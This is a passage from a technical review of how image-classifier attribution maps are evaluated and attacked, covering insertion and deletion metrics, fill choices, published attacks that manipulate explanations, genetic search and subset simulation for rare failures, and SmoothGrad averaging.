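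### A change to the scoring code

The size of LA's lead also depends on a correction to the scoring code. According to Zhu and colleagues, the public code for several earlier methods ranked the red, green and blue values separately. Each step restored the same number of values from each channel, even if the map put most of the importance in one channel. Zhu and colleagues ranked all the values together instead, and published results from both versions of the code.

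| Network | LA's insertion lead over the best rival, corrected code | Same lead, older code |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.105 | 0.045 |
| VGG16 | 0.092 | −0.005 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.150 | 0.059 |

With the older code, AttEXplore is slightly ahead of LA on VGG16, with 0.443 against 0.437. On deletion, AttEXplore scores lower than LA on all four networks with the older code but higher on all four with the corrected code.

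The correction makes sense for a map that scores every colour value, but ranking whole pixels is also reasonable. The formulas of Schinagl and colleagues give each pixel a single rank and restore its three colour values together, which is closer to how a person reads a heat map. Zhu and colleagues report no results for whole pixels.

An appendix repeats the experiment on apparently a second sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With the corrected code, LA again has the highest insertion score on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG16. But the MaxViT-T columns are identical to the VGG16 columns for all twelve methods. They give LA 0.301 on MaxViT-T, compared with 0.671 in the main results, so someone probably copied the VGG16 figures by mistake. The table for the older code, which covers the same photographs, doesn't have this problem. In it, LA leads on all four networks, including VGG16, where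 its lead is 0.011. AttEXplore's small lead on VGG16 in the first sample is therefore weak evidence that it is better on that network, but its advantage on deletion under the older code holds in both samples.

### Reproduction and outside comparisons

LA appeared at the ACM Multimedia conference in 2024, and a reproducibility companion paper followed in 2025. ACM Multimedia assigns two reviewers to each companion paper. They work through technical problems with the original authors, write a section about the review and become co-authors. The only badge available in 2025 was "Results Reproduced". A companion paper that passes this review is useful evidence that the released code produces the published results, especially since LA's printed pseudocode contains errors. The review does not independently test whether those results support the method.

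Later comparisons have tended to leave LA out. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) compares a new attack-based method with AGI, AttEXplore, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Guided IG, but not LA, on 1,000 photographs per network. It reimplements AttEXplore from the published equations, which is a better check on AttEXplore than reusing the original code.

A closer comparison comes from a group that overlaps with LA's inventors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, introduce AttEXplore++, which replaces AttEXplore's attack with stronger ones. They cite LA without including it in their tables. Most of their scores for other methods are within a few per cent of those in LA's older-code appendix, so the two papers probably used the same photographs and scoring code. If so, we can compare their insertion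 scores:

| Network | LA | AttEXplore++ |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.496 | 0.534 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.447 | 0.438 |
| VGG16 | 0.320 | 0.349 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.676 | 0.637 |

Each method wins on two networks. AttEXplore++ has some advantage here because its inventors chose the attack for each network after seeing the results. The plain gradient map also scores 0.397 on Inception-v3 in LA's appendix but 0.198 in the AttEXplore++ paper. Such a large difference for the simplest method in either table suggests that the two groups of experiments processed the gradient differently.

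The AttEXplore++ experiments also suggest that sampling random points may help. One attack, GRA, uses gradients at randomly drawn neighbours of each point on its path. It scored higher on insertion than a basic gradient-sign attack on all five networks, for example 0.438 against 0.271 on ResNet-50. But GRA has to compute extra gradients for the neighbours, and its noise can reach four times the attack's own radius, so the two attacks differ in both the compute they use and the region they sample.

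In the same experiments, insertion and deletion scores hardly changed across three random seeds. An average score can stay the same while individual maps change a lot, so this doesn't show that the explanations are stable either.

### Can a half-erased photograph test an explanation?

All of these results rely on giving a network partly blank images. Its training data may have contained nothing like them, and its output may reflect the strange shape of the blank area more than the loss of what was there. The choice of fill also affects the output.

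In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills, including black, average colour and noise. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed greatly from one fill to another. They also proved that this dependence on the fill exists for a linear score, w·x + b. Replacing x_i with zero lowers the score by w_i x_i, whereas adding random noise to x_i changes the score by an amount that depends only on w_i.

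Suppose a linear model has two inputs, with weights of 1 and 3 and values of 0.9 and 0.2. Setting the first input to zero changes the output by 0.9, and setting the second to zero changes it by 0.6, so the first matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by an average of 0.5 for the first input and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more. A zero fill therefore favours methods that multiply the gradient by the image, while noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

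The choice of fill could affect the result of LA's ablation of the radius. LA's map includes the factor x_i under the proportional radius but not under the constant one. If the fill was black, we would expect the proportional radius to do better even if the neighbourhood made no difference. Zhu and colleagues describe the fill only as something like an all-black or all-white image, so the ablation would be worth repeating with several fills.

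They prefer insertion to deletion because, they argue, minor features can't be judged once the major ones are gone. If that is right, only the first few steps of a deletion test should count. Insertion produces the same images as removing the least important features first, so they consider it more informative.

Picard and colleagues found evidence for the opposite. At each step, they used the network's internal features to measure the distance from the altered image to the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Deletion starts from an intact photograph and accumulates most of its score before the probability collapses, whereas insertion starts from a blank image.

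Insertion did rank the methods more consistently across fills. Picard and colleagues attribute this to the strange starting image, which favours whichever method gets the network back to familiar input in the fewest steps. Restoring familiar input quickly could be useful in a map, but it doesn't show what the decision on the intact photograph depends on. If unfamiliar inputs are a good reason to distrust integrated gradients, as Zhu and colleagues argue, they are also a reason to distrust insertion.

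A better fill might help. Picard and colleagues searched for an image that produces zero activation in the network's penultimate layer, so that it carries as little information as possible for that network. Using this image as the fill removed information with less distortion than the standard fills. However, the search may not find an image that produces exactly zero activation, and every network needs its own fill.

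Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, use an FGSM step instead of blanking. The step moves every value by one grey level. They then undo these changes in the order given by the map and measure how quickly the class probability recovers. To check the test, they included a map of random numbers, which should rank last, and the output of an edge detector, which should rank second to last. The table shows how often this happened across 15 combinations of dataset and network.

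| Test | Random map last | Edge map second to last |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Insertion into a black image | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Insertion into a blurred image | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Undoing an FGSM step | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

On average, deletion even rated the random map slightly above Grad-CAM, a popular explanation method. These results are a serious problem for deletion and give some support to Zhu and colleagues' preference for insertion, though insertion with a black fill also failed often.

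SmoothGrad ranked first on all three datasets in the FGSM test, and the plain gradient ranked second. Nieradzik and colleagues did not include LA. Their test has its own bias, because undoing the change to one value lowers the loss by about ε times the size of that value's gradient. To first order, the ideal map for this test is therefore the absolute gradient. LA's map comes from the same kind of step and would probably benefit too. The test measures sensitivity to tiny changes well, but it can't show whether a map captures the effect of removing an object.

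Another option is to compare maps with hand-drawn boxes around the objects, as *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* does in addition to insertion and deletion. This avoids unnatural images, but it penalises a correct explanation if the network relies on the background. Nieradzik and colleagues reject such comparisons for this reason.

Schinagl and colleagues instead train a network to produce maps that score well on insertion and deletion. They rank whole regions during training, partly to prevent pixel-level shortcuts. When a method is trained on these scores, doing well on them is not independent evidence that its explanations are faithful. LA is not trained on them, so its high insertion scores are more informative in that respect.

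### An experiment on following sign flips

LA's formula defines importance through the average absolute gradient over the half-size box. Any set of points can estimate that average, so it is easy to compare ways of choosing points fairly. The experiment below uses a constant half-radius h on the pixel scale from 0 to 1 and the loss of the original class, and it does not multiply by brightness. Each version gets 20 gradients per photograph, one at the photograph itself and 19 at other points. The versions differ only in how they choose those 19 points.

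| Version | How it chooses the points | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | Each value moves by a random amount between −h and h | – |
| Random corners | Each value moves by h, up or down at random | Going to the corners |
| Random flips | It starts at the first gradient-sign corner and then moves randomly chosen values to the other side | Starting where the loss is high |
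| Gradient-sign sampling | It follows LA's untargeted rule | Following the sign flips |

At each step, the version with random flips should move as many values as gradient-sign sampling does, and choose them from values with gradients of similar size. Small gradients flip sign more easily, so without this matching the comparison could not separate the effect of following the flips from the effect of moving unimportant values.

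The main comparison should count any gradients that gradient-sign sampling wastes on repeated corners, since LA would also compute them. A further run could restart from a random corner whenever the sequence repeats, to measure how much the repeats hurt the results.

The tester would then measure four things:

1. **Accuracy.** On 100 of the photographs, compute a reference map from 1,000 separate uniform draws, and compare each version's map with it by rank correlation.
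2. **Faithfulness.** Compute insertion and deletion scores with black, average-colour and blurred fills, and run the FGSM test. Include a random map and an edge map to check that each test can recognise a bad explanation.
3. **Stability of the map.** Recompute each version's map at ten slightly altered copies of those 100 photographs. Reuse the same random numbers each time, so that differences come from the photograph and not from the sampling.
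4. **Changes found.** Record the average and largest difference between the signed gradient at the photograph and at the sampled points, with the number of distinct points and the share that change class.

For one network and one radius, the four versions need 80,000 gradients on 1,000 photographs. The reference maps need another 100,000, and the altered copies another 80,000. The total of 260,000 is well below the 420,000 that the full version of LA needs for the same photographs with 20 steps and s = 20. Repeating the experiment at several radii and on networks with and without ReLUs would therefore be practical.

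Comparing gradient-sign sampling with random flips isolates the value of following the gradient. If the two perform equally well, LA's good insertion scores must come from another part of the method, and a tester could use random corners instead. Random corners can be drawn independently, so the usual bounds on the failure rate would apply to the set of corners.

On the toy loss, gradient-sign sampling found the largest change immediately but overestimated the average slope in dimension 2. If real networks behave the same way, gradient-sign points would be useful for finding large changes in a map, and uniform draws would be better for estimating averages.

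## Searching for the worst point and estimating rare failures

Gradient-sign sampling moves the image in the direction that increases the loss, so it finds a large change in the map only if the map also changes in that direction. Suppose the loss depends on one pixel value as ReLU(x − 0.5), and the pixel starts at 0.55 with a radius of 0.1. The slope is 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it, so the map drops to zero in the lowest quarter of the ball. Gradient-sign sampling moves the pixel up to 0.65, where the slope is still 1. The map therefore looks stable however many steps the tester allows, although ten uniform draws would usually find the change.

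To search for the worst case directly, a tester can maximise the change in the map instead of the loss.

### Maximising the change in the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, wrote the task as an optimisation problem:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class,

where I is the attribution map and D measures the difference between two maps. They took the absolute value of every map entry and scaled each map to add up to 1, so only relative importance counts. They tried three versions of D:

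- The top-k attack lowers the total importance of the k dimensions that ranked highest at the start.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass (the average position, weighted by importance) as far as it can.
- The targeted attack raises the total importance of a region that the attacker chooses, such as a cloud above a truck.

Each attack works like PGD with D in place of the loss. After 300 steps, it returns the point with the largest D among those that kept the original class.

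Ghorbani and colleagues tested the top-k and mass-centre attacks on SqueezeNet, a small network, using 512 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. As a control, they randomly moved every pixel value up or down by ε. When ε was 8 grey levels, the maps before and after these random changes shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. Two unrelated maps of a 224 by 224 photograph would share about 2%. Both attacks reduced the overlap much more than the random changes did, without changing any predicted class. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three explanation methods to attack.

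If top-1,000 overlap is the measure that matters, a tester can show that these maps are unstable by changing the image at random, without any search. But the random changes mostly affected small patches and left the map's overall shape in place, while the mass-centre attack moved the highlighted area to another part of the photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the centre's movement matched what people saw better than overlap or rank correlation did.

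They also compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the class score fastest. In a model with a single nonlinearity, S = g(w·x), the best sign step is the same for both, so following the loss would also find the largest change in the map. For 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 photographs, they describe the two directions as orthogonal. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so this suggests that following the loss is almost no help in finding where the map changes most.

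### Why the search needs second derivatives

A gradient map consists of first derivatives, so finding out how it changes takes second derivatives. If the map is ∇S and D is the squared distance from the original map, then

∇D(x′) = 2 H(x′) (∇S(x′) − ∇S(x)),

where H is the Hessian of the class score. For a photograph with 150,528 values, H has about 23 billion entries. The search never needs the whole table, only its product with one vector, which software can compute by differentiating the backward pass. This usually costs a few times as much as an ordinary gradient.

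The two maps are equal at the original image, so the bracketed difference is zero and the search has no direction to follow. It has to start from a slightly altered copy of the image.

ReLU networks have a worse problem. H is zero inside each linear piece, so ∇D is zero too, and nothing there indicates where the nearest border is. Ghorbani and colleagues solve this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search:

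softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz)).

Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 around z = 0, and a larger β makes the rise steeper. The table shows the effect on the one-pixel loss at its starting value of 0.55.

| Activation | Slope | Second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.62 | 2.35 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.993 | 0.66 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |

With β = 10, the search has a clear direction, but the slope matches the ReLU's poorly. Raising β to 100 makes the slope almost right, but the signal then fades quickly away from the border and is only 0.00003 at x = 0.65. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, therefore start with β = 10 and raise it to 100 during the search. They report that raising β this way gives slightly better results but isn't essential.

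Both groups test the finished image on the original ReLU network. That check is necessary because the smooth network's map can change where the original's doesn't. With β = 10, the slope in the one-pixel example falls from 0.62 to 0.38 at the lower wall and rises to 0.82 at the upper one. A search that starts just above 0.55 ends at the upper wall, where the ReLU network's map hasn't changed, while one that starts just below ends at the lower wall, where the map has vanished. Half the random starts therefore fail, so five independent starts all fail about 3% of the time.

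*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) avoids the replacement by explaining the log-probability of a class instead of its raw score. The softmax is curved, so the second derivatives aren't zero even in a ReLU network. This is simpler, and the search runs on the network that people use. But the curvature comes only from shifts between the class probabilities, so the search still can't detect a nearby ReLU border. With two classes, the second derivatives are proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class, and this factor falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999.

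### Copying the map of another photograph

Dombrowski and colleagues set themselves a harder task than changing the map. They wanted to turn it into a particular target map, h_t, by minimising

‖h(x′) − h_t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output, and γ sets how much the output matters. The second term keeps the whole output close to its original value, which is stricter than keeping the winning class.

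For each of six explanation methods, one attack altered 100 ImageNet photographs so that VGG-16's explanation maps would match those of other, randomly chosen photographs. In one example, a picture of a dog got the map of a cat. Most searches took 1,500 steps. VGG-16 still assigned every photograph to the same class, the median change in its output was about 0.001, and the new maps closely resembled their targets. The attack also worked on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121.

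These results show that an attacker can control what the map displays, not just scramble it. They don't give a max-sensitivity, because the objective has no fixed radius. To find the worst point in an epsilon-ball, a tester has to clip the image to the ball after every step and maximise the map's distance from the original map, instead of moving it towards a target map.

A fixed ReLU network has a finite number of linear pieces and so a finite number of possible gradient maps, which limits how much the map can change. Sarpong and Commey say the two attack papers show that the change can be made arbitrarily large, but that can't be literally true of such a network.

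### Searches from 2025 and 2026

Mehrpanah and colleagues scale the maps to length 1 and search for the highest score, defined as the distance between the maps minus a penalty for changes in the log-probabilities. They trained networks on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The average score was 0.61 for a ResNet-50 and 0.11 for a vision transformer with ReLUs. Because the penalty only lowers the score, the average angles between the maps were at least about 35 and 6 degrees.

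How a network is trained can matter as much as its architecture. Raising the learning rate reduced the ResNet-50's score from 0.61 to 0.10. Replacing its ReLUs with a smoother function after training gave a perfect score of 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. A stability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the network's accuracy.

Some explanations are easier to attack because they don't involve a gradient. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, divides an image into patches, and a map can show how similar each patch is to a phrase. These similarities are ordinary outputs of the network, so an attacker needs only first derivatives to change them. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) uses this to shift CLIP's maps towards irrelevant regions while keeping the prediction. The paper reports the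 overlap between the top patches before and after the attack as an intersection over union, which is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

On ImageNet, this figure was between 0.45 and 0.55 for three versions of CLIP, so roughly 62% to 71% of the top patches stayed the same. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, about 84% to 93% stayed the same. The attack clearly works on some images, but its average effect is smaller than the paper's claim of substantial manipulation suggests. The attack also limits how many pixels change but doesn't set a small limit on how much each one changes, so the results don't apply to an l-infinity ball.

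Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, need only the model's predictions and explanations. Their attack takes three steps:

1. Find the class that the model ranks second for the photograph, and choose an image that the model assigns to that class with high confidence.
2. Explain the chosen image and select its most important colour values.
3. Blend those values into the original photograph with a small weight α, leaving the rest unchanged.

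On ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, this blending changed the maps much more than Gaussian noise did at the same α. Pesce and colleagues judge the size of the change to the image by visual similarity, but the blending formula also sets a strict limit. Each pixel value moves by α times the difference between the two images, so on a scale from 0 to 1 it can't move by more than α. With their smallest weight, 0.03, the altered image lies in an l-infinity ball of radius 0.03, about the same as the common 8/255. A tester could add the altered image to the sample with very little extra work.

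When one of these searches succeeds, the fault may lie in the network rather than the explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map may describe the network correctly at both points, in which case the network itself is fragile. In *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), Kiourti, Singh and colleagues argue that existing tests largely ignore differences in the model's output and propose a metric intended to expose weaknesses of the explanation method instead of the network.

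### Two kinds of failure

The gradient searches above all require differentiating the map or something close to it. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses only the network's outputs and the finished maps, so its methods also work for LIME and SHAP, which explain a prediction by altering the input many times.

They compare maps by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two maps differ only in scale and a constant. A correlation below 0.4 makes the maps inconsistent and one above 0.6 makes them consistent, with no verdict in between. These limits come from a rule of thumb, and users can choose others. With them, Huang and colleagues define two failures:

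| Failure | Predicted class | Correlation with the original map |
|---|---|---|
| Changed map | Same | Below 0.4 |
| Unchanged map | Different | Above 0.6 |

Looking for strange explanations won't reveal an adversarial example that leaves the map unchanged. But an unchanged map isn't always an error, since the gradient map of a linear classifier with two classes can correctly stay the same when the class changes.

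Huang and colleagues measure the difference between two maps as the reciprocal of their correlation, which fails when the correlation is negative. A map that is nearly the reverse of the original, with a correlation of −0.8, gets a difference of −1.25 and counts as consistent under the general definition. Elsewhere they write the condition as a correlation below 0.4, which handles this case correctly. Using 1 minus the correlation would also avoid the problem, because it increases steadily from 0 for identical patterns to 2 for reversed ones.

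### Genetic search

To find the worst changed map, Huang and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered images and repeatedly recombines the best ones:

1. **Start.** Draw 1,000 altered copies of the image at random from the ball.
2. **Score.** Compute the map and predicted class of each copy. Its fitness is the difference from the original map, with a minus sign if the class has changed.
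3. **Select.** Choose parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
4. **Cross.** Swap a random half of the values between two parents to make two children.
5. **Mutate.** Alter some of the children's values at random, keeping each child in the ball.
6. **Repeat.** Return to the scoring step, and stop after 500 rounds or when the results no longer improve.

Suppose three copies keep their class and have correlations of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 with the original map. Their fitness values are 1.25, 2 and 5, so the search selects them with probabilities of 15%, 24% and 61%. Copies in the wrong class have negative fitness, which can't serve as a probability, so a program has to set it to zero or shift the scale.

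The search for unchanged maps has an extra stage because adversarial examples are rare in the ball. At first, fitness is the highest score among the other classes minus the original class's score. Once more than half of the population is misclassified, the search favours misclassified copies whose maps are most like the original image's.

Huang and colleagues compared genetic search with simple random sampling on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and celebrity face photographs (CelebA). Each method had 500,000 samples per image, and the results are averages over 100 images.

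| Dataset | Radius | Max-sensitivity, genetic search | Max-sensitivity, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 36.1 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 328.1 | 38.5 |
| CelebA | 0.05 | 192.2 | 11.3 |

Even with half a million draws, random sampling underestimated max-sensitivity by a factor of at least 2.4 on MNIST, 8.5 on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CelebA. Genetic search found the higher values even though its fitness function used the mean squared difference between maps rather than max-sensitivity. This is strong evidence that the maximum over a few random draws can be far too low.

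In another experiment, the search lowered the average correlation to 0.06 on MNIST, 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 on CelebA without changing the class. It also found misclassified images whose maps had average correlations of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.86 with the originals. A deliberate search can therefore find both failures in these networks.

### Subset simulation

Genetic search finds bad points but doesn't show how much of the ball they fill. Random draws can estimate that share if failures are fairly common. For rare ones, Huang and colleagues use subset simulation, a technique from reliability engineering that breaks a small probability into larger ones:

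P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1)).

Each event F_i is part of the one before it, and the last is the failure itself. Here P(F₂ | F₁) means the share of the points in F₁ that are also in F₂. With five factors of 0.1, the product is 0.00001. To estimate how often the map's correlation falls below 0.4, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 uniform points and compute the correlation at each.
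2. Find the level that separates the lowest 100 correlations from the rest, for example 0.85. About a tenth of the ball lies below this level.
3. Start random walks from those 100 points. Each step proposes a small move and accepts it only if the new point stays in the ball, keeps the class and has a correlation below 0.85. Otherwise the walk stays where it is.
4. Collect 1,000 points from the walks and find the lowest tenth again. If the new level is 0.73, about 1% of the ball lies below it.
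5. Continue until the level reaches 0.4, and multiply the shares together.

The share in the last round can differ from 0.1. If the first four rounds each contribute a factor of 0.1 and 300 of the 1,000 points in the fifth have correlations below 0.4, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3 = 0.00003.

If the points were independent, the squared relative error would be about the sum of (1 − p)/(pN) over the rounds, where p is the share of points that pass a round and N is the number of points per round. Five rounds with p = 0.1 and N = 1,000 give 0.045, or a relative error of 21%. Simple random sampling needs about 2.2 million draws to estimate a probability of 0.00001 as precisely.

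Huang and colleagues report how many samples each method needs for the same error, averaged over ten images. Their logarithms correspond to these probabilities:

| Dataset | Failure | Estimated probability | Subset simulation | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Changed map | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 15,000 | 1.1 × 10⁷ |
| MNIST | Unchanged map | 2.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 27,500 | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed map | 0.45 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
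| CIFAR-10 | Unchanged map | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 40,000 | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| CelebA | Changed map | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 35,000 | 9.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| CelebA | Unchanged map | 2.0 × 10⁻³¹ | 80,000 | 4.7 × 10³¹ |

The paper says that subset simulation needed fewer samples in all six cases, but it tied with random sampling for changed maps on CIFAR-10. The figures for random sampling must have been calculated rather than measured, since nobody can draw 10³¹ images.

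More importantly, the sample counts leave out most of the computation. Each step of a random walk needs a new map to check whether the move is acceptable, and the standard setting is 250 steps. At that setting, the 15,000 samples for changed maps on MNIST require up to 3.75 million maps, about a third of the 11 million that random sampling needs. This is a much smaller reduction than the table implies, though the reduction is still very large for probabilities of 10⁻¹¹ and below.

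The smallest estimates are less trustworthy than the rest. Huang and colleagues checked the method against 100 million random draws, which can't measure probabilities much below 10⁻⁸. The error formula also assumes that points from the random walks are independent, so the real errors are probably larger.

Averages across images can mislead too. For changed maps on CIFAR-10, another experiment with 100 images gives an average equivalent to 8 × 10⁻⁹, compared with 0.45 in the table. Both experiments average logarithms, which lets a few tiny probabilities dominate. If one image has a failure rate of 90% and another has a rate of 10⁻¹⁶, their average on this scale is about 10⁻⁸, even though the first map is useless. Publishing the estimate for each image is better.

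The similarly named "stability rate" in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) is the share of perturbations that preserve the model's prediction. It does not measure whether the map changes.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends on whether the tester wants to know how common a change is or how large it can get. The amounts of computation given below are for one image.

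| Method | Best use | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | Measuring how common a change is | 1,000 maps |
| Gradient-sign sampling | A quick look for a large change | Up to 20 gradients |
| Gradient search | Finding the largest change in a map that depends on gradients | 300 steps per start, each costing a few gradients |
| Genetic search | Finding the largest change when gradients are unavailable or unhelpful | 500,000 maps |
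| Subset simulation | Estimating a probability too small for uniform draws | About 1 million maps for a probability of 0.00001 |

For a gradient map, it makes sense to start with uniform draws, then run a gradient search from several of them, including the one that changed the map most. Genetic search takes hundreds of times as much computation, so it is better for checking a few important images. Huang and colleagues found that results changed little after 300 rounds or with populations above 500, so 150,000 maps may be enough.

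Subset simulation is worth the computation mainly when rare accidental failures matter, for example in a system that processes millions of images. A low failure probability does not protect against deliberate attacks. On CelebA, the estimated probability of a changed map averaged about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ over 100 images, yet genetic search reached an average correlation of 0.08. An attacker could therefore find a failure that a thousand random draws would almost never reveal.

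If a search finds a large change and the tester confirms it on the original network, that proves the map is unstable. The largest change found is always a lower bound on the true maximum. A search that finds nothing does not prove that the map is stable, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same point about adversarial examples. The search may have started in the wrong place, as half of the starts do in the one-pixel example, or followed a smooth network that differs from the real one. More steps won't help if the search is already stuck.

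Testers can still check whether a search is working. It should find a larger change in the explanation than an equal number of random draws does, and it should find a known instability, such as one deliberately built into a small network. The report should give the number of starts and steps, and show whether the maximum was still rising when the search stopped. Even a search that passes these checks can miss the worst point, and only a proven upper bound can rule out a larger change than the one it found.

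## Averaging over the ball for steadier and provable explanations

A tester who has computed attribution maps at many points near an image can also average them. The average often changes less than the original map when the image changes, and in some cases its change has a provable limit.

A network with one input shows why. Suppose its score is

S(x) = x + 0.005 sin(1000x).

The sine term never moves the score by more than 0.005, but the slope is 1 + 5 cos(1000x), which varies between −4 and 6. The gradient map gives the input a value of 6 at x = 0 but −4 at x = 0.00314, less than one grey level away. Around both points, the average slope over any interval much wider than a ripple is about 1, which is also the rate at which the score rises over longer distances.

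### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad does the same for images:

M(x) = (1/n) Σ_k ∇S_c(x + z_k),

where z_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues recommended a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond about 50 draws. At 15%, σ is 38 grey levels, so the noisy copies look visibly grainy. SmoothGrad therefore averages over a much wider region than most stability tests examine.

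Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that, with Gaussian noise, the average converges over many draws to the weights of the linear function that best fits the network's outputs on the noisy copies. Weight i is the covariance between the output and input value i, divided by σ². In the ripple example, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. SmoothGrad therefore estimates how the score responds, on average, to changes of about σ, rather than the slope at the image itself.

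They also give a bound on the number of draws:

n ≥ C (G/e)² ln(d/δ),

where G is the largest gradient, e the error we are willing to accept, d the number of input dimensions, δ the chance of a larger error and C an unspecified constant. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The number of dimensions matters much less. With δ = 0.05, going from 15 dimensions to the 150,528 of a photograph multiplies the bound by only 2.6. Because C is unknown, the formula can't tell a tester how many draws to use. In their experiments, Agarwal and colleagues found that 100 to 200 were enough, but these were small networks with 2 to 15 inputs, and none of them classified images.

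The ripple example needs more draws because its slopes have a standard deviation of about 3.5 around their average of 1. The standard error is 0.5 after 50 draws and 0.35 after 100, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 1,250.

A simple check for sampling error, which works for any network, is to compute two averaged maps from separate sets of n draws and take the cosine similarity between them. A value of 0.5 means that the sampling error in each map is about as long as the true average, and four times as many draws would raise the similarity to about 0.8. If the similarity is low, some of the instability in a later test will come from the sampling.

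### The choice of noise changes the map

Two testers who use the same network, image and σ can still get different average gradients if only one of them clips the noisy samples. In the toy loss 2x₁ − 5(x₂ − 0.02)² − 0.5x₃, the second gradient entry is −10(x₂ − 0.02). If x₂ is a black value, it starts at 0, and the entry is 0.2 at the image. With σ = 0.15 and no clipping, the entry also averages 0.2 over the samples. Clipping turns every negative draw into 0, which raises the average of x₂ to 0.06 and changes the average entry to −10(0.06 − 0.02) = −0.4, with the opposite sign and twice the size.

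The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) averages over an l2 ball instead of using Gaussian noise. Its example images compare Gaussian noise with σ = 0.2 to an l2 ball of radius √3σ, or about 0.35. That radius would give the same amount of noise as the Gaussian if the ball were l-infinity. In an l2 ball around a 224 by 224 photograph, a radius of 0.35 changes a typical value by less than a quarter of a grey level, and the Gaussian copies lie 224 times as far from the image.

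Such differences may not show up in an average score. Wang and Kong also used 5,000 ImageNet photographs to run a pointing game, which measures how much of the positive attribution falls on the right picture in a grid. Integrated gradients scored 0.402 without averaging, 0.409 with uniform noise and 0.411 with Gaussian noise.

### Does averaging make a map more faithful?

The infidelity score of Yeh and colleagues, which compares predicted with actual changes in the output, is

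the average of ( I·Φ(x) − [S(x) − S(x − I)] )² over perturbations I,

where Φ(x) is the map and I·Φ(x) the change it predicts. The tester chooses the perturbations, for example by blanking random squares of the photograph.

Their example of how averaging can help is a function of two inputs, a and b, that depends on only one of them at a time, switching whenever the gap between them passes a whole number. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1). Averaging over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5) at both points. If b rises from 11.9 to 15.9, the output rises by 2. The original map predicts no change, a squared error of 4, while the averaged map predicts a rise of 2.

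Two theorems extend this to other functions. One bounds the max-sensitivity of the averaged map by the average max-sensitivity of the original maps at the sampled points. When the image moves by u, every sampled point z also moves by u, so the change in the average is the average of the changes Φ(z + u) − Φ(z). A single u rarely causes the largest change at every z, and changes in opposite directions cancel.

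This doesn't guarantee an improvement at every image. At x = 2, the gradient map of the one-unit ReLU network is zero and stays zero if the input moves slightly. Within 1.5 of that input, the slope is 1 at a sixth of the points and 0 at the rest, so the averaged map is 1/6. It changes by 0.033 if the input moves by 0.1. The averaged map is therefore slightly less stable, but it no longer implies that the network's only input is irrelevant.

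The theorem on infidelity reads

infidelity of averaged map ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity of the original maps nearby.

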